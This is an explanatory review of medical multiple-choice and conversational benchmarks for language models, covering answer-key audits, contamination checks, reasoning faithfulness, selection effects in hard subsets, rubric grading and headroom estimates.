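| Group of questions | Checked | Faulted | Key wrong or outdated | Another choice equally good | Ambiguous or flawed |
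|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| Four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| Sample of those solved by all twelve | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The audit faulted 65 of the 107 questions but found a wrong or outdated answer key in only 19. It upheld the other 42, which the models presumably missed because they were hard, so a better model could still answer some of them correctly. Removing the 125 faulted questions raises every model's score by two to three points and hardly changes the ranking. The best model misses almost 12% of the full set, so by this audit, faulty questions account for at most about a quarter of its errors.

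No clinician checked these verdicts, and a language model may make the same errors as the models it audits. The audit is least reliable where models agree with a faulty key. Claude found no fault in the 60 questions that every model had solved, whereas Google's physicians objected mostly to questions that Med-Gemini had answered in line with the key. Even if Claude's verdicts are right, zero faults in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to 5%, or about 70 of the 1,448. The audit also skipped questions on which the four leaders agreed on an answer that differed from the key while a weaker model matched it, and faulty keys could be common there.

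#### Votes across models

A vote among all twelve models had not beaten the best single model, but Nananukul and Kejriwal also looked for the best committee of each size. The best four-model committee reached 89.4%, 1.1 points above the best single model, at 3.1 times the cost. This gain is overstated because the researchers chose the committee from 495 possible combinations using the same questions they scored it on. The six smaller models together scored 85.1%, below the 86.8% that the best of them scored alone.

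### Questions without their choices

When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer choices, the fall in mean accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9% was partly a loss of lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share *K* of the questions and guesses at random on the others, its expected score with four choices is

$$K + \frac{1-K}{4}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the scores without choices.

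| Benchmark | With choices (%) | Without choices (%) | Without choices, plus random guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 88.0 | 59.3 | 69.5 |
| MedMCQA | 76.3 | 40.7 | 55.5 |
| MedBullets | 78.0 | 49.6 | 62.2 |
| All three | 82.3 | 50.9 | 63.2 |

Guessing explains about 12 of the 31 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal attribute much of the drop to the models' use of the choices, either to rule out implausible ones or to recognise the answer. Warner and colleagues found a related effect when they compared two versions of MedBullets. Adding a wrong fifth choice lowered accuracy, especially for smaller models, although they had also shuffled the choices.

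Recognising an answer still takes medical knowledge, and doctors taking an exam do it too. The study did not test doctors without the answer choices, so it cannot show whether models depend on the choices more than doctors do.

Part of the drop also comes from questions that have several correct answers once the answer options are removed, such as a MedMCQA question that asks for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth. The study does not count these questions. Scores fell most on MedMCQA, by 36 points compared with 29 on MedQA, as we would expect if MedMCQA has more questions of this kind. But MedMCQA may also ask for facts that are harder to recall without seeing the options.

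Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded each free-text answer by comparing it with the text of the correct choice. It seems to have done this reliably. It accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct choice word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one. A veterinarian reviewed 50 verdicts, agreed with 49 and called one borderline, although the review form already showed the grader's verdict and reason. These checks establish that the grader could tell whether an answer matched the key, but a rejected answer could still be medically correct if the question had two good answers, because the key lists only one.

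Another possible explanation, based on the study's cost records, is that the models reasoned much less without the answer choices. The text per question, including the prompt, fell from about 5,700 tokens to about 530 for Qwen 3.5 9B, and from about 1,600 to about 180 for MedGemma 27B. Shorter prompts account for some of this, but the questions average 82 words, so 180 tokens leave room for little beyond the prompt and the answer. MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B and Qwen 3.5 9B lost the most accuracy, between 37 and 40 points, and all three wrote very little in this test. The study interprets the large losses of the two MedGemma models as a sign that medical training makes a model depend more on the choices, but the lack of written reasoning could explain them equally well.

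When the answer choices were removed, the average gap between larger and smaller models grew from 10.1 to 13.4 percentage points. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that multiple choice makes smaller models look better than they are. But in their supplementary analysis, the gap does not widen when measured as odds of a correct answer instead of percentages. The same difference in ability produces a smaller percentage gap when scores are high, so the gap could have grown simply because the scores were lower.

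### Choices without their question

To look for contamination, Nananukul and Kejriwal also showed each model only the four answer choices and asked it to write the question. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the generated question tested the same knowledge as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, on 9.3%.

The answer choices often give away a question's topic, which may help explain a figure as high as a quarter for questions that the models could not see. The invented question in the first section had the choices *Candida albicans*, *Escherichia coli*, *Neisseria gonorrhoeae* and *Staphylococcus saprophyticus*. A medical student who had never seen the original might well use this list alone to propose a question about the cause of a young woman's urinary infection.

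The models scored higher on questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points with the choices and 14.5 without. Either memory or difficulty could explain this pattern, since a question about a well-known fact is easier both to answer and to reconstruct from its choices. A supplementary analysis in the study separates the two by comparing different models on the same question. If memory were responsible, the models that could reconstruct a question should also be the ones that answered it correctly. The association almost disappeared in this comparison, with an odds ratio of 1.07, where 1 means no association.

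Two further checks also failed to find memorised text:

- Claude Opus 5.5 read 120 successful reconstructions twice. Both times it judged that 107 of them could be inferred from the choices and textbook knowledge, and it found none with a distinctive detail from the original. This check is weak, because the prompt had told the models not to invent details about the patient.
- The researchers gave each model the first half of 180 questions and asked for the rest. In half of the runs, they also told the model which benchmark the question came from. A model that has memorised a benchmark should do better when it knows the name, but the average overlap with the real text was 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without, on a scale from 0 to 100. Nearly exact completions were rare in both cases (10 and 4 out of 2,160).

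These results make it unlikely that the models recite the benchmarks, although the tests, like the MELD test of GPT-4, would miss answers that a model had learned without the wording. Even if every reconstruction came from memory, the reconstructed questions could not account for most of the scores. Depending on the model, 7% to 25% of the questions in the set were both reconstructed and answered correctly, and accuracy on the questions that models failed to reconstruct still averaged 81.0%.

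A more direct test uses questions written after a model was trained, such as those in the Japanese exam on which o1-preview scored 95.6%. MedBullets is newer than MedQA, and every model scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower on it, but that may be because its cases are harder. The strongest models reconstructed about 30% of the questions in each benchmark. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend releasing new benchmark questions on a fixed schedule and reporting separate scores for those published after a model's training.

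### Whether written reasoning drives the answer

A benchmark score depends only on the answer a model chooses, but users may read its written reasoning as the basis for that choice. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested whether it is, using fourteen models and 200 questions each from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU. Eleven were open models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other three were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

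In one experiment, researchers changed a clinical detail in the question, such as the patient's age or sex, the severity of the illness, or whether a symptom was present. They then checked whether the new detail appeared in the model's reasoning and whether the answer changed. When they replaced "acute" with "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning still referred to the acute illness and its answer stayed the same.

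In 72.9% of cases across the eleven open models, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change. The reasoning mentioned the new detail in only 10.5%. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible for 98.5%, so an unchanged answer is often appropriate. The detail's absence from the reasoning is therefore more informative than the unchanged answer. A model might take the new detail into account without repeating it, but the figure was similar, at 74.3%, when a second language model judged the reasoning by its meaning.

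Xu and colleagues also damaged the reasoning itself by cutting it short, deleting or reordering steps, or replacing a decisive word, and then had the model continue from there. The median change in accuracy across the fourteen models was about zero, and twelve of them changed by at most 1.7 points. The question was still in the prompt, so a model could have solved it again from the beginning. So these models do not need the damaged steps, but they may still use intact reasoning when they have it.

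Xu and colleagues' third result, that chain of thought did not improve accuracy over direct answers, is less convincing. In their tests, Llama 3.1 8B lost 12.1 points with chain of thought and averaged 51% over the four benchmarks. Nananukul and Kejriwal measured between 58% and 78% for the same model on the three benchmarks both studies used. The earlier ablation on Llama found a gain of almost 17 points on MedQA. Xu and colleagues' set-up probably lost correct answers.

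Xu and colleagues use "decorative" to mean that the written steps do not determine the answer, which is a weaker claim than saying that the steps misdescribe how the model reached it. The evidence is mainly about small models. The researchers had stored only the answers from the three closed models, so they could not check whether the changed details appeared in the reasoning. Reasoning must affect the answer at least sometimes in models whose accuracy improves with it, as GPT-4's did with Medprompt. But a correct answer on these exams is not evidence that the accompanying explanation is sound.

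### Headroom on each benchmark

Headroom is the gap between the best current score and the highest attainable score. A rough estimate treats only the questions that all twelve models missed as unattainable. For MedQA, the table uses GPT-6.1 Sol's higher score from October 2026.

| Benchmark | Best score (%) | Attainable by this estimate (%) | Headroom in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 96.9 | 99.1 | 2.2 |
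| MedBullets | 89.1 | 98.3 | 9.2 |
| PubMedQA | 81.6 | 91.6 | 10.0 |
| MedMCQA | 83.8 | 95.2 | 11.4 |

These estimates are probably too high, because one of the twelve models can match a wrong key by luck. If each model independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that all twelve miss the question is only 0.9¹², or 28%, so most questions with a wrong key would count as attainable. A smaller error makes the estimates too low, because some of the questions that all twelve missed are sound and a better model could answer them.

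By any of these measures, models have almost no room left to improve on MedQA. If the physicians were right that 2.9% of the answer keys are wrong, and a perfect model was marked wrong on exactly those questions, it would score 97.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol got three fewer questions right than that.

Scores on MedMCQA and PubMedQA stall at similar levels, but apparently for different reasons. On MedMCQA, each provider's larger model beat its smaller one by an average of 10.8 points, compared with 8.8 on MedQA. Larger models can store more facts, and MedMCQA's short questions mostly test single facts and leave little to reason about. A vote of the six larger models reached 85.3%, so the best single model's score is probably not the limit. Part of the remaining gap comes from the garbled choices and missing units rather than a lack of knowledge, but nobody has published a relabelling of MedMCQA by physicians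 like the one for MedQA.

On PubMedQA, neither size nor extra reasoning seems to help much. The larger models led by only 1.3 points on average, and all fourteen models, from those with 4 billion parameters to providers' flagships, scored between 74.8% and 81.6%. Warner and colleagues found that more reasoning improved the scores of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on almost every benchmark, but PubMedQA was one of two exceptions. The models are given the abstract, so they rarely need to recall a fact, but they still have to choose between "yes", "no" and "maybe". Careful readers can differ on that choice, and the best score has barely risen since 2023, so the real headroom on PubMedQA may be much smaller than 10 points.

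## Exam questions selected or written to be hard

MedQA scores can rise by only about two more points, so the benchmark can't show much improvement from a better prompt or a better model. To build harder tests, some researchers keep only the existing questions that most models get wrong, and others write new questions or rewrite existing ones to make them difficult.

### How MedicalAgentsBench selects its questions

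Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, started with about 10,000 questions from eight datasets and kept 862. A question counted as hard if fewer than half of the tested models answered it correctly. The benchmark takes 100 questions each from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with up to ten choices) and MedExQA, which covers smaller fields such as audiology and speech therapy. Another 200 come from MedXpertQA, 89 from MedBullets and 73 from the medical subjects of MMLU.

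Shao and colleagues screened for contamination with MELD, a method Microsoft had applied to GPT-4. It checks whether a model can complete a question from its first half. OpenAI's models reproduced little, with a median similarity of 20% to 25%. Several open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, had much higher similarity and reproduced some MMLU questions almost exactly. Shao and colleagues therefore compared prompting methods only on OpenAI models.

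Every model reproduced less of the hard questions than of the full datasets. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the hard set tests reasoning rather than memory. But the difficulty filter would lower reproduction anyway, because it drops questions that most models answer correctly, and a model usually answers a question correctly if it remembers it.

Four medical students also rated how much reasoning the questions need by counting the minimum number of steps to the answer, from one (recalling a single fact) to five or more. They rated ten ordinary and ten hard questions from each of nine sets. The ordinary MMLU questions mostly needed one or two steps, while the hard ones tended to need four or five. The students agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but on MedBullets kappa was only 0.11.

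A printed example casts some doubt on these counts. A man who delivers packages has a fever, chest pain and a widened shadow near the heart on his X-ray, and the question asks for a characteristic of the likely organism. The correct choice is a D-glutamate capsule. All four students counted three steps, but the printed reasoning reaches the correct choice by wrongly attributing this capsule to the pneumococcus. The capsule belongs to the anthrax bacterium, and the man's work with packages is a clue to that diagnosis.

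### How much of the fall in scores is built in

The hard questions lower scores dramatically. The table compares GPT-4o with o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025. All numbers are percentages.

| Source | Random guessing | GPT-4o, all questions | GPT-4o, hard | o3-mini, all questions | o3-mini, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 25 | 88.2 | 32.2 | 93.0 | 52.9 |
| MedMCQA | 25 | 76.3 | 25.2 | 77.5 | 24.1 |
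| PubMedQA | 33 | 79.3 | 8.8 | 79.3 | 16.0 |
| MedBullets | 20 | 70.6 | 18.8 | 82.2 | 50.3 |
| MMLU, medical | 25 | 90.9 | 24.8 | 93.5 | 35.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 10 or more | 68.6 | 20.8 | 69.7 | 15.0 |
| MedExQA | 25 | 84.8 | 18.1 | 85.6 | 18.1 |
| MedXpertQA, reasoning | 10 | 22.6 | 6.8 | 34.0 | 25.1 |
| MedXpertQA, knowledge | 10 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 31.8 | 14.9 |

GPT-4o's accuracy falls from 88.2% on MedQA to 32.2% on the questions selected from it as hard. Shao and colleagues take this as confirmation that the selected questions demand deeper reasoning. But GPT-4o was one of the ten models used to select them, so the filter would produce a large fall whatever the questions tested. A question was selected only if fewer than half of the models, which means at most four, answered it correctly. The ten models therefore cannot average more than 40% on the answers used for the selection.

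GPT-4o scored 88% on the full set of 1,273 MedQA questions, missing about 150. About 68 of those errors were among the 100 hard questions, where it scored 32%. It scored about 93% on the other 1,173.

Selection also makes later improvements look larger. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and a tester keeps the 200 or so it missed. Its score on those questions is zero. If the tester asks them again with the same prompt, the expected score is 80%. This is regression to the mean. Real models repeat most of their mistakes, so the increase is smaller in practice, but it will look like a gain from a new prompting method unless the tester also reruns the plain prompt on the selected questions.

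### What prompting adds on the hard questions

Shao and colleagues tested nine methods on the hard set. The table shows the average score over the nine groups of questions, in percent, for some of them:

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 11.0 | 17.9 | 27.8 |
| Chain of thought | 19.7 | 26.2 | 33.0 |
| Chain of thought with a majority vote | 19.4 | 25.9 | 32.3 |
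| Medprompt | 18.1 | 24.3 | 33.6 |
| Several personas in one model | 20.0 | 27.9 | 34.5 |
| MDAgents | 17.2 | 24.2 | 35.2 |

MDAgents has several copies of a model take different roles and discuss the question, and the amount of discussion depends on the question's complexity. The study's text gives slightly different figures for o3-mini, 32.7% with chain of thought and 35.1% with MDAgents.

Random guessing would average a little over 20% on these questions. Shao and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini scored 11.0% with a plain prompt, and that automatic prompt optimisation nearly doubled this to 20.1%, about the same as guessing. A score far below guessing means that the model tends to pick particular wrong answers, so any change that disrupts this tendency can raise the score without improving its medical reasoning. On the hard PubMedQA questions, none of the methods raised any model's score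 to the 33% expected from guessing.

The results for o3-mini are better evidence, because it started above the guessing level. But more than half of its average gain from chain of thought comes from MMLU-Pro, where its score rose from 15.0% to 40.3%. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, improved similarly on those questions, from 11.2% to 35.7%. The scores with plain prompting may have been unusually low because of the filter or the answer format. Excluding MMLU-Pro, chain of thought raised o3-mini's average by only 2.5 points, and MDAgents raised it by 4.8.

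With MMLU-Pro excluded, chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's average by about 7 points. o3-mini gained less, although it had plenty of room to improve, which fits the idea that training has taught reasoning models part of what prompts used to elicit. The selection effect weakens this comparison, because GPT-4o started further below its usual performance and could rebound more.

Medprompt raised each model's average by 6 to 7 points over the plain prompt, similar to the 6.3 points it had added to GPT-4's MedQA score over a simple few-shot prompt. But chain of thought alone did better than Medprompt on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o1-mini (28.2% against 26.7% for o1-mini). Only o3-mini did slightly better with Medprompt. Medprompt's other steps therefore added little or nothing on these questions. Shao and colleagues describe their version only as multi-round prompting with an ensemble, so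 it may differ from Microsoft's.

Adding a majority vote to chain of thought lowered the average for all four models, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. The drops are small, but a drop is expected on questions that a model usually gets wrong.

### Faulty answer keys in a hard subset

A filter that keeps the questions most models miss will also collect questions with wrong answer keys. If 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key and a tester keeps the 100 that models miss most often, up to 30% of the hard set is faulty, compared with 3% of the original. More generally, if a share *f* of the questions is faulty, a faulty question has a chance *q* of passing the filter, and the filter keeps a share *h* of all the questions, the faulty share of the hard set is

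$$f_{\text{hard}} = \frac{q f}{h}$$

In the example, *f* is 0.03 and *h* is 0.1. The share is 30% if every faulty question passes and 15% if half of them do.

Google's physicians judged about 37 MedQA answer keys wrong. If all of those questions were among the 100 from MedQA in the hard set, about 37% of the 100 would be faulty. The true share is probably much lower, because models often give the same answer as a faulty key, as Med-Gemini did. Still, Nananukul and Kejriwal's automated audit flagged as faulty more than half of the questions that all their models missed.

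Shao and colleagues used models from different developers so that the selection of hard questions would not depend on the weaknesses of one company's models. The medical students also looked for answer keys that contradict current guidelines, missing information and questions without clinical relevance. A question was discarded if at least two students agreed on an objection. One discarded question had an answer key that assigned chewing to the glossopharyngeal nerve, although the trigeminal nerve controls it.

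This review eliminated 21 questions: five with wrong answers, five with too little information and eleven that were not clinically relevant. The ten questions with the first two faults would be about 1% of the candidates, but the physicians had found those faults in 6.7% of the whole MedQA test, before any selection for difficulty. The students therefore probably missed many faulty questions. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of "hard" is partly circular and call for measures of difficulty that do not depend on model performance.

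### How MedXpertQA rewrites exam questions

Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) built *MedXpertQA* by filtering existing exam questions and then rewriting them. They collected 37,543 questions from the USMLE, its counterpart for osteopathic doctors, 17 American specialty board exams and several sources with medical images. The final benchmark has 4,460 questions, 2,455 with only text and 2,005 with images.

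The first filter used records of how people had answered. For each question, Zuo and colleagues compared the share of people who chose each option with the ideal result, in which everyone chooses the correct one. They measured the difference with the Brier score. If a question has *N* options, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of people who chose option *i*, and *c* is the correct option, the score works out as

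$$B = \frac{(1-p_c)^2 + \sum_{i \neq c} p_i^2}{N}$$

A higher Brier score means a harder question. Suppose 40% of people answer each of two questions correctly. On the first, the rest split evenly among three wrong options, and the score is 0.12. On the second, 50% choose the same wrong option and 5% choose each of the other two, and the score is about 0.15. The score therefore also reflects how tempting the most popular wrong option is. Zuo and colleagues set different cut-offs for questions that experts had rated as easy, medium or difficult.

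In the second filter, three small language models answered each text question four times, and a question counted as too easy if any one model was right all four times. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also answered each question once. Together, the two filters cut the text questions from 26,675 to 2,612.

GPT-4o and Claude then reworded the questions so that a model could not answer by recognising the published text. They also wrote new wrong answers to bring each text question up to ten choices, which makes guessing less useful. A model that can answer 40% of the questions correctly and guesses the rest would average 55% with four choices, but 46% with ten.

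Letting models write the choices caused many errors. Licensed doctors found that 399 text questions, about 15% of the total, had options that did not apply. Another 73 contained inconsistent information. The reviewers corrected most of the faults and deleted 223 questions from the whole benchmark.

In the first tests on text questions, GPT-4o scored 30.4%, DeepSeek-R1 37.8% and OpenAI's o1 44.7%, although o1 answered only a tenth of the set. Medical students and trainees preparing for licensing exams averaged 42.6%, but they answered the original questions, before the models added more choices. Zuo and colleagues also chose the questions partly for how often these same people got them wrong. A model that scores above 42.6% therefore does not necessarily outperform exam candidates in general.

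The same problem affects some model scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.3%, 9 points below GPT-4o. Part of this gap may come from the selection, because the filter used the same version of Claude that was tested but an earlier version of GPT-4o.

MedXpertQA is nonetheless much harder than the older exams for models that played no part in the filtering. Warner and colleagues found that the 61 models they tested averaged about 24% on it, compared with 78% on MedQA. MedXpertQA was the hardest of their benchmarks that a script can grade.

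### HealthBench Hard

In OpenAI's HealthBench, a model replies to a conversation about health instead of picking from answer choices, and a second model grades the reply against a list of criteria. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Language models generated most of the conversations.

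Criteria can carry positive or negative points. As *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) explains, the score for a reply is

$$s = \frac{\text{points for all criteria that the reply meets}}{\text{sum of all positive points available}}$$

Suppose a patient describes chest pain. A reply earns 10 points for advising emergency care, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for clear language, and loses 5 for a wrong drug dose. A reply that earns only the points for emergency care and gets the dose wrong scores (10 − 5)/20, or 25%. Individual scores can be negative, but the average over all conversations cannot fall below zero.

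HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations that were difficult for the leading models of 2025, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). It therefore has the same selection problem as MedicalAgentsBench. Selecting for difficulty could concentrate disputed criteria in it, just as it concentrates wrong answer keys in a hard set of exam questions.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that physicians disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, and in 30% of the cases where the criterion was whether the model had asked for necessary information. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B, used as a grader, agreed with individual physicians slightly better than the physicians agreed with one another (0.698 against 0.672, where 1 is perfect agreement). If doctors disagree on more than a fifth of gradings, the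 highest attainable score is probably well below 100%, but nobody has established what it is.

Scores also depend on the grader. *MedPsy* (2026) tested five models using three families of grading models and found the same ranking each time, though the scores differed. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the scores, as long as the same grader marks every model.

Longer replies tend to meet more grading criteria. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) corrects for this by deducting 0.784 points on HealthBench Hard for every 100 characters beyond 2,000 and adding the same amount for every 100 characters below. The correction lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 38.3% to 32.0% and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's from 38.6% to 41.2%. KMed-31B, whose replies averaged about 4,100 characters, fell from roughly 42% to 25%, and from first to last among the three models. A prompt that asks for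 more detail could also raise the uncorrected score by making replies longer.

### Scores in late 2026

Scores on MedXpertQA's image questions are approaching the maximum. *Sage-Med* (November 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Sol at 88.2%, compared with 56.3% for o1 in early 2025. That leaves room for at most 12 more points, and less if some of the answer keys are wrong.

GPT-6.2 Sol scored 61.3% on MedXpertQA's text questions, so they can still distinguish between strong models. They are also hard for models that do not reason in writing. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, October 2026) tested four models that return a probability for each choice without generating any text. It measured how well these probabilities separate right from wrong choices, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best result was 0.99 on MedQA and 0.94 on MedBullets, but only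 0.77 on MedXpertQA.

Scores on HealthBench Hard are further from 100%, with the best around 40%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.6% with its reasoning switched off, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the current best is probably higher. In August, *HealthBench-Psych* tested models on 119 hard conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 scored 41.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 40.8% and GPT-5.5 40.4%. These scores are too close to rank the three models.

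MedicalAgentsBench's published scores come from models available in early 2025, and newer models would do better on part of it. GPT-6.1 Sol got only 40 questions wrong in the entire MedQA test. Even if all 40 were among the 100 MedQA questions in the hard set, it would score 60% on them, compared with 52.9% for o3-mini. If many of its errors fall outside those 100, its score on them may already be close to the highest achievable.

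A test can also be so hard that it fails to distinguish between models. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on 32 unusual surgical cases, and no system passed more than eight. On the 11 multiple-choice cases, six of the seven answered exactly two correctly. Eleven questions are too few to rank seven systems reliably, but even on a larger test, scores this close to the guessing level would provide little information about the systems' ability.

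### The case for keeping easy questions

Hard questions are useful for ranking strong models, but a hospital may care more about how often a model fails on routine questions. A model that receives 1,000 routine questions a day and answers 99% of them correctly still makes ten mistakes daily. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that models' worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than their average suggested.

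Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, make the case for testing consistency on easy tasks. Their benchmark has 544 prompts, none of them medical, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The researchers ran every prompt six times and calculated the chance that four runs drawn from those six would all be correct. If *c* of the six runs are correct, this chance is

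$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

If a model answers a prompt correctly in five of six runs, its accuracy is 83%, but its pass^4, the chance that four runs drawn at random from those six are all correct, is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the pass^4 values for the four prompts in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly in a single run, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only 85.8% of families. The stricter measure also separates models that look similar in ordinary accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in ordinary accuracy, but 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be correct.

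Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97.8% of the time and its errors are independent, it gives 16 correct answers in a row only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, with an accuracy of 97.8%, gave 16 correct answers in 92.4% of families, because its errors were concentrated in a few prompts. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time and half from prompts it failed only sometimes. Running each question only once does not distinguish these two kinds of failure.

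Kelly and colleagues also selected their questions for difficulty. They kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it in at least one of four attempts, and they chose the variants in a similar way, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions. However, 16 of the 18 models in the final test came out after they had finished collecting prompts, so this selection distorts the ranking less than the filter in MedicalAgentsBench does.

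Such a filter can collect many doubtful questions, as their quality check shows. After removing the prompts that people found difficult, they had 251 families, of which they discarded 115 (46%) because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. Not all of these were errors in the answer key, but the share is far larger than the roughly 2% of questions that the students removed from MedicalAgentsBench.

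The study gives no comparable figure for human consistency because it did not ask people to answer each prompt several times or to solve the variants. People answered 90.8% of the final original prompts correctly, less than the best models. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors in reading images, so the results are less relevant to written medical questions. A more relevant finding is that in 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the changed detail. The small models that ignored the change from "acute" to "chronic" mountain sickness may have made a similar mistake.

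*CLEAR* makes familiar medical questions harder by replacing the correct answer with "None of the above". The prompt tells the model to select this option after ruling out the others, so a model that knows why each of the others is wrong should still get full marks. The paper tests 17 models on MedQA, MedMCQA and a set of published case challenges from the medical journal *JAMA*.

All 17 models did much worse in this test. On the *JAMA* cases with three wrong choices, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half of the time and GPT-4o about 30%. GPT-5.2 chose the option in 25% of cases when it read "I don't know" and in 20% when it read "I need assistance". *CLEAR* defines the "humility deficit" as the gap between a model's accuracy when the correct answer is present and its rate of rejecting the choices when it is absent. The deficit generally grew with model size, because larger models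 became better at finding the correct answer but did not improve as much at rejecting the choices when it was missing.

In another version, the models could choose between "None of the above" and "I don't know". On average, they chose "I don't know" in 5% to 9% of cases but picked a wrong answer in 52% to 71%. For some models, including GPT-5.2 on the *JAMA* cases, offering this option increased the number of wrong answers.

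Some of these choices may be less dangerous than they appear. The *JAMA* cases ask what the doctor should do next, and the second-best option may still be reasonable when the best is removed. The study did not test doctors on the altered questions, so it is unclear how often they would reject all the choices. The main tests also asked for an immediate answer. Chain of thought did not solve the problem, but it raised the rate of correct rejections by an average of 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the *JAMA* cases.

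Both approaches could make saturated questions useful again, such as the 668 MedQA questions that all twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison answered correctly. If a model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly in each run, its chance of doing so four times in a row is 81%, which leaves more room for differences between models to appear. Repeating those 668 questions with reworded cases, and sometimes without the correct choice, would show which models are reliable on medical material they seem to have learned.

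## Diagnosis from full cases and from information revealed in stages

A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options and provides all the relevant findings. A doctor seeing a new patient has to think of the disease unaided and work out which questions and tests would reveal it. Researchers have built benchmarks for both abilities, mostly from teaching cases published in medical journals.

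### Case conferences and ranked guesses

Full cases usually come from the case conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1923. A doctor at Massachusetts General Hospital studies a patient's history, examination and test results, argues for a diagnosis in front of colleagues, and then learns what the patient had. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) points out that the patients are real but the write-ups are highly curated, with a bias towards rare diseases and unusual forms of common ones.

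Without answer choices, a model writes a ranked list of possible diagnoses, which doctors call a differential diagnosis. Top-*k* accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first *k* on the list. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is its position in case *i*, then over *N* cases

$$\text{Top-}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[r_i \leq k]$$

Top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess, while top-10 accuracy counts a correct diagnosis anywhere in the first ten. In 2024, Google's Med-Gemini, which had scored 91.1% on MedQA, ranked the correct diagnosis first in only 30.7% of the journal's cases and included it in its top ten in 72.3%. In about 42% of the cases, then, it listed the right disease but ranked another first. A list of ten may be a useful reminder for a doctor who is stuck, but treatment usually requires choosing one diagnosis.

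Grading also requires deciding whether two names refer to the same disease. Some studies use doctors for this and others use a second language model. Stricter graders give lower scores, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

### Clinical-reasoning prompts on easy and hard questions

Prompting a model to reason as doctors do might help it. Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, compared ordinary chain of thought with four prompts of this kind. One instructed the model to list the possible diagnoses and then narrow them down. The "intuitive" prompt instructed it to match symptoms and signs to diseases, and the "analytic" prompt to work through the underlying physiology. The Bayesian prompt instructed it to start with a probability and update it with each finding. All five prompts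 contained the same two example questions, with reasoning written in each prompt's style.

For the easier test, Savage and colleagues took 518 MedQA questions that ask for a diagnosis and removed the answer choices. Technical errors left 498 for GPT-4. Two doctors graded each answer without knowing which prompt had produced it, and a third settled disagreements. The harder test used 300 of the journal's cases. It tested only GPT-4, using ordinary chain of thought and the prompt that had done best for GPT-4 on MedQA.

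| Prompt | GPT-3.5, MedQA (%) | GPT-4, MedQA (%) | GPT-4, journal cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 46 | 76 | 38 |
| Differential diagnosis | 38 | 78 | 34 |
| Intuitive | 48 | 77 | |
| Analytic | 40 | 78 | |
| Bayesian | 42 | 72 | |

The differential-diagnosis prompt led by 2.2 points on the MedQA questions and trailed by 4.2 points, or about 13 cases, on the journal cases. Neither difference is statistically significant. The prompt therefore showed no sign of helping on the harder cases, even though GPT-4's score there could have risen by 62 points.

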